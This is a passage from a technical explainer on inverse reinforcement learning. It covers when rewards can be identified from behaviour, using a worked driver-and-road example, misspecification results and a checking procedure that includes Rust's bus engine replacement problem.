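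If the 0.9 were a reward for reaching the coast rather than for setting out, the two drivers would still behave alike after the landslide. When the reward has the form R(s,a,s'), shaping adds γ · h(s') − h(s), which does not depend on T. As Cao and colleagues note, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this form of shaping preserves the optimal policy in every MDP.

But R(s,a,s') has its own ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call S'-redistribution in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. The observer can move reward from one outcome of an action to another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. At φ = 0.8, a driver who gains 1 from punctuality and loses 1 from lateness values the short road at 0.6, and so does a driver who gains 0.75 from punctuality and doesn't mind lateness. At φ = 0.5, the first takes the short road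 with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.679. The road example has avoided this problem by fixing the reward for a punctual trip at 1.

### The driver or the road

Even with that reward fixed, the choices can't determine θ if φ is unknown. A driver with θ = 4 and φ = 0.8 values the short road at 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. A driver with θ = 1 and φ = 0.5 values it at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Both take it with probability 0.5, so every recorded choice has the same probability under either pair, and even a million choices don't change the odds between the pairs. If θ and φ can take any value, every pair with θ = φ/(1−φ) gives the same choice probabilities.

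Arrivals can separate the pairs because they are direct evidence about φ. If 16 of 20 short trips arrive on time, the likelihood ratio is 47 to 1 in favour of θ = 4 with φ = 0.8.

This works only if the driver's belief ψ depends on the truth φ. Otherwise, arrivals cannot shift the odds between the two explanations of the driver's choices. If the belief is right nine times in ten, as in an earlier example, even an unlimited record of choices and arrivals can raise the posterior for θ = 4 only to 0.9.

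### Ways to restore identification

**A known reward in each state.** If the observer knows the reward of one action in every state, there are |S| fewer unknowns, leaving as many unknown rewards as the policy has independent probabilities. Economists often set this reward to zero for an action such as doing nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless, because a wrong value can still fit the demonstrations perfectly.

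Suppose the long road has a toll that the observer doesn't know about, which lowers the road's reward to −0.2. A driver with θ = 1 then takes the short road with probability 0.832. The observer, who still assigns the long road a reward of 0, infers θ = 0. When φ drops to 0.5, the observer expects the driver to take the short road with probability 0.731, but the true probability is 0.599.

Rawat and Rust also give an estimator that fits any policy without using any information about the expert's goals. In the notation used here, it is R(s,a) = (1/β) · log π(a|s), which gives every state a soft value of zero. For the driver with soft Q-values who first chose between the train and the car, it reproduces the car's probability of 0.812. If φ fell to 0.5, that driver would take the car with probability 0.667, but the estimator would still predict 0.812.

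**A formula with few parameters.** Rust described Zurcher's rewards with two numbers, and the driver's reward has one. The policy has more numbers than there are unknowns, so it can determine the parameters if their effects are distinguishable. But the formula may be wrong, and the conclusions can depend heavily on it. For example, the result of the test of whether Zurcher looked ahead depended on the shape assumed for the cost curve.

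**The same reward under different dynamics.** Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. Their test looks for functions w and w̃ of the state that satisfy

w(s) − γ · Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) · w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Σₛ' T̃(s'|s,a) · w̃(s')

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. Two rewards that both fit must differ by a shaping term in each environment, so their difference has to take both forms at once. If every solution has at least one constant function, the rewards can differ only by a constant.

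The town and the coast pass this test. The equations for staying put force w and w̃ to be equal. Driving to the coast always succeeds in one environment and succeeds half the time in the other, so its equation then forces w to be the same in both places. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition as a matrix rank, which must be 2|S|−1, or 3 here.

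Passing the test does not guarantee a usable estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations must also be well conditioned, or small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. If the landslide made only 1 per cent of attempts fail, the driver with R_h would set out with probability 0.5024 instead of 0.5. Telling the two drivers apart at two standard errors would then take about 180,000 choices in town, compared with 44 when half the attempts fail.

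The expert must also know both sets of dynamics and have the same preferences under both. For the driver with the toll, we can work out from the frequencies of 0.832 at φ = 0.8 and 0.599 at φ = 0.5 that a punctual trip is worth 1.2 more than the long road and a late one 0.8 less. If the driver had not noticed the fall in φ, the same calculation would give misleading values.

Experts with different discount factors can provide the same kind of contrast, but the observer must know the factors or have enough experts to infer them. In a small test with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that for every pair of discount factors, some reward reproduced both policies. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. People may also not discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents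 With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, in the episodic problems it covers, rewards that explain the behaviour of someone who discounts differently equally well can have different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the two discounting rules give the same weight to a reward one step away.

**Choosing the environment.** An observer who can change the environment doesn't have to wait for it to change on its own. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who ran the maze experiment described earlier, choose the next environment by its Bayesian regret. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest average loss over the current posterior. The loss under each possible reward is measured against the optimal policy for that reward. The expert then gives the next demonstration in the environment where this smallest average loss is largest.

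Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to two drivers, one who gains 1 or loses 1 on the short road and one who gains 0.75 or loses nothing. At φ = 0.8 both drivers prefer the short road, so a learner who takes it has no regret. The regret is largest at φ = 0.36, where the short road is worth −0.27 to the first driver and 0.27 to the second. They would take it with probabilities 0.367 and 0.633, so one more demonstration at that φ is informative.

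A road that was never on time would distinguish the two drivers faster, with probabilities of 0.119 and 0.5. The rule does not select it because the long road is at least as good for both drivers, so the learner already knows what to do. Kleine Buening and colleagues intend this, because they see no point in using an expert's time to learn about differences that would not change the learner's policy. They prove that once the largest regret reaches zero, the posterior mean reward gives an optimal policy in every environment the learner could have chosen. Learning the driver's actual preferences would require a different rule.

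### What the posterior does without data

Bayes' rule returns a posterior even when the record cannot distinguish between candidates, and the posterior odds between those candidates are the same as the prior odds. In the town-and-coast example, suppose an observer's prior gives each reward an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After any number of trips, the observer will favour the indifferent driver over the one with R_h by 2.5 to 1, solely because the prior gives smaller rewards higher density.

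The effect is harder to notice when the data determine some combination of the unknowns. Suppose the observer has seen enough choices to be certain that P(short) is 0.5, but has seen no arrivals, and gives φ a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If θ has a uniform prior between 0 and 10, its posterior median is 2.3. If the prior runs from 0 to 100, the median is 9.0. The choices determine only the value of the short road, so the posterior for θ still depends heavily on the range of its prior. This is easy to miss because both posterior medians are well below the prior medians of 5 and 50, which looks like learning about θ.

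### Errors in the model

So far the observer's action model has been correct. When the observer's model of the actions or the dynamics is slightly wrong, the result depends on how many different rewards the observer allows.

Skalse and Abate consider the worst case, in which any reward is possible. They measure the distance between two rewards by comparing how the rewards rank policies, where 0 means the same ranking, 1 the opposite ranking and about 0.5 no relation. They prove that if the observer's dynamics or discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The result covers optimal, Boltzmann and causal entropy experts.

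An error of 0.01 in φ can lead an observer to infer a reward that reverses the driver's preference. When φ = 0.8, a driver with θ = 1 values the short road at 0.6. An observer who uses φ̂ = 0.79 could explain the driver's choices perfectly with a reward of −24.6 for being on time and 95.4 for being late, since 0.79 · (−24.6) + 0.21 · 95.4 = 0.6. But with the true φ = 0.8, this reward makes the short road worth −0.6.

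A sensible prior would rule out such a reward. If a punctual trip has a fixed reward of 1, the same error in φ̂ changes the estimate of θ only from 1 to 0.905. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

Restricting the rewards can also make a harmless error harmful. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that β is the only part of the action model that an observer can safely get wrong, if the observer uses the Boltzmann model and wants the full ranking of policies. A wrong β is safe because the observer can rescale all the rewards to compensate, but fixing punctuality at 1 prevents this rescaling. An observer who assumes β = 5 for a driver with β = 2 and θ = 1 infers θ = 2.8, and predicts that at φ = 0.5 the driver will take the short road with probability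 0.011 instead of the correct 0.5.

An observer who only wants the best policy can tolerate more misspecification. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Boltzmann model then works for any expert who gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. Causal entropy experts do not always take the best actions most often. For a driver with θ = 1 who always takes the better road, the car is worth 0.6, so a train worth 0.65 would be better. But soft Q-values give the car 0.732, so an expert who plans with them takes the car 54 per cent of the time, and an observer using optimal Q-values would conclude that the car is better.

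Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by asking about average error. They too have a negative result: when actions are continuous, an expert whose policy is almost exactly what the observer assumes can still cause a very large error in θ. But they construct this expert by altering probabilities at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, they prove that

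E[ ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed policy, and c measures how sharply the log of each action's probability curves as θ changes. The condition is that this curve bends downwards everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become attractive again. The driver whose speed rises with θ violates it, because the value of the short road falls until θ = 2 and then increases.

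For an expert with false beliefs about the dynamics, they bound D by 2|A| · Rmax / (1−γ)² times the largest error in the transition probabilities. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the multiplier is 400. An error of 0.01 in one success probability counts as 0.02, because the failure probability is also wrong by 0.01, so the bound is 8. This is too loose to be useful, because the divergence would be only 1.6 even if the observer gave a probability of 1 per cent to an action the expert took half the time.

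The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more informative. On three small grids where moves went wrong 30 per cent of the time, the simulated experts underestimated this risk. Small differences between the true and assumed policies led to small errors in the inferred reward, and these errors grew less than proportionally as the differences increased. The pattern was similar for short-sighted experts and, in Lunar Lander, for experts who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning.

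Hong and colleagues also collected landing attempts from 10 people, who tended to crash because they did not allow enough for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these people and then moved the observer's model towards it step by step. The inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate as the model improved. But each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, which leaves little room for an absurd reward to compensate for a wrong model. Skalse and Abate also object that the theory assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems do not have.

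A wrong action model can matter more than the expert's mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared observers who knew how a simulated expert was irrational with observers who always assumed a Boltzmann expert. The wrong assumption harmed the observers' inferences far more than any difference between the types of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann expert concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

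Better algorithms can help with errors in the dynamics. Skalse and Abate cite Viano and colleagues, who designed an algorithm to reduce the effect of a mismatch between the expert's and the learner's dynamics. Learning the action model from the same demonstrations is less promising. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot recover both the reward and the action model from one data set just by preferring the simplest combination of the two.

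### A checking procedure

Before collecting any data, an observer can choose a value of θ, simulate records from it and try to recover it. With φ known and five trips, the posterior favours the true value in 67 per cent of records simulated with θ = 1 and 81 per cent of those simulated with θ = 4. With 50 trips, the figures are 97 and 98 per cent. If φ is unknown and the simulated records contain no arrivals, the observer cannot distinguish the driver with θ = 4 and φ = 0.8 from the one with θ = 1 and φ = 0.5, however many trips are simulated.

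econirl's *Bus engine replacement* (2026), part of the documentation of a software package, applies this check to a simplified version of Rust's problem. The simulation covers 500 buses over 80 periods, with a true running cost of 0.01 per mileage class and a replacement cost of 2. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm recovered 0.012 and 2.011 on average. The running cost is about 20 per cent too high, but the resulting policy lost almost nothing, both on the original buses and after a change in the transition probabilities.

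The same test shows the damage from a wrong action model. The simulated manager used soft Q-values, as maximum causal entropy assumes. A method based on the entropy of whole trajectories lost about 140 times as much as the causal method, both before and after the transitions changed. A neural network version of the causal model came within 0.0092 of the true choice probabilities, compared with 0.0075 for Rust's algorithm, but its regret on the original buses was 3.35, compared with 0.0007. A method can evidently match the expert's choices closely and still recover a poor reward. These figures come from three replications of one small problem, so they are not enough to rank the methods in general.

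The next step is to vary the priors on the reward and the dynamics separately, using the real record. For the driver's usual five trips on a road where φ is 0.8 or 0.5, the posterior for θ = 1 was 0.762. Raising the prior probability of φ = 0.8 from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers this posterior from 0.890 to 0.726. Raising the prior probability of θ = 1 from 0.2 to 0.8 raises it from 0.444 to 0.927. The observer should report this range, because readers who start with different opinions about the driver can still disagree after seeing the five trips.

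The observer should then simulate new records from the posterior and compare them with the real one, looking at actions and outcomes separately. A single score for the whole record can hide a bad model of the expert, because the transitions can dominate it, as they did in Rust's study, where they made up about 95 per cent of the log-likelihood. For the driver who hears about jams on the radio, the fault shows only in the outcomes. A θ of about 1.5 explains how often that driver takes the short road, but if 39 of 40 short trips are punctual, that result has a probability of only about 1 in 700 under the observer's belief that φ = 0.8. The observer should also check the order of events, because if the driver avoids the short road after each late arrival, a stationary policy can match the overall frequencies and still be wrong.

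The hardest test is to predict behaviour under changed dynamics. Predicting trips held back from the original record cannot replace it, because equivalent rewards predict those trips equally well. The observer should first compute what the remaining candidates predict and then choose a change for which their predictions differ. For example, the two drivers both use the short road half the time. If roadworks finish and both learn that φ is now 0.95, they will take the short road with probabilities 0.818 and 0.858, and it would take over 300 trips to tell them apart. If snow lowers φ to 0.5 and both know it, the probabilities are 0.047 and 0.5, and a week or two is enough.

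Rawat and Rust report recent work showing that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the record, so those predictions do not need this test. For example, if the city paid drivers a bonus worth 0.3 for using the long road, and the payment didn't change the traffic, each driver would take the short road with probability 0.354. The observer can therefore advise the city on the bonus without knowing which driver is which, but not on resurfacing the short road.
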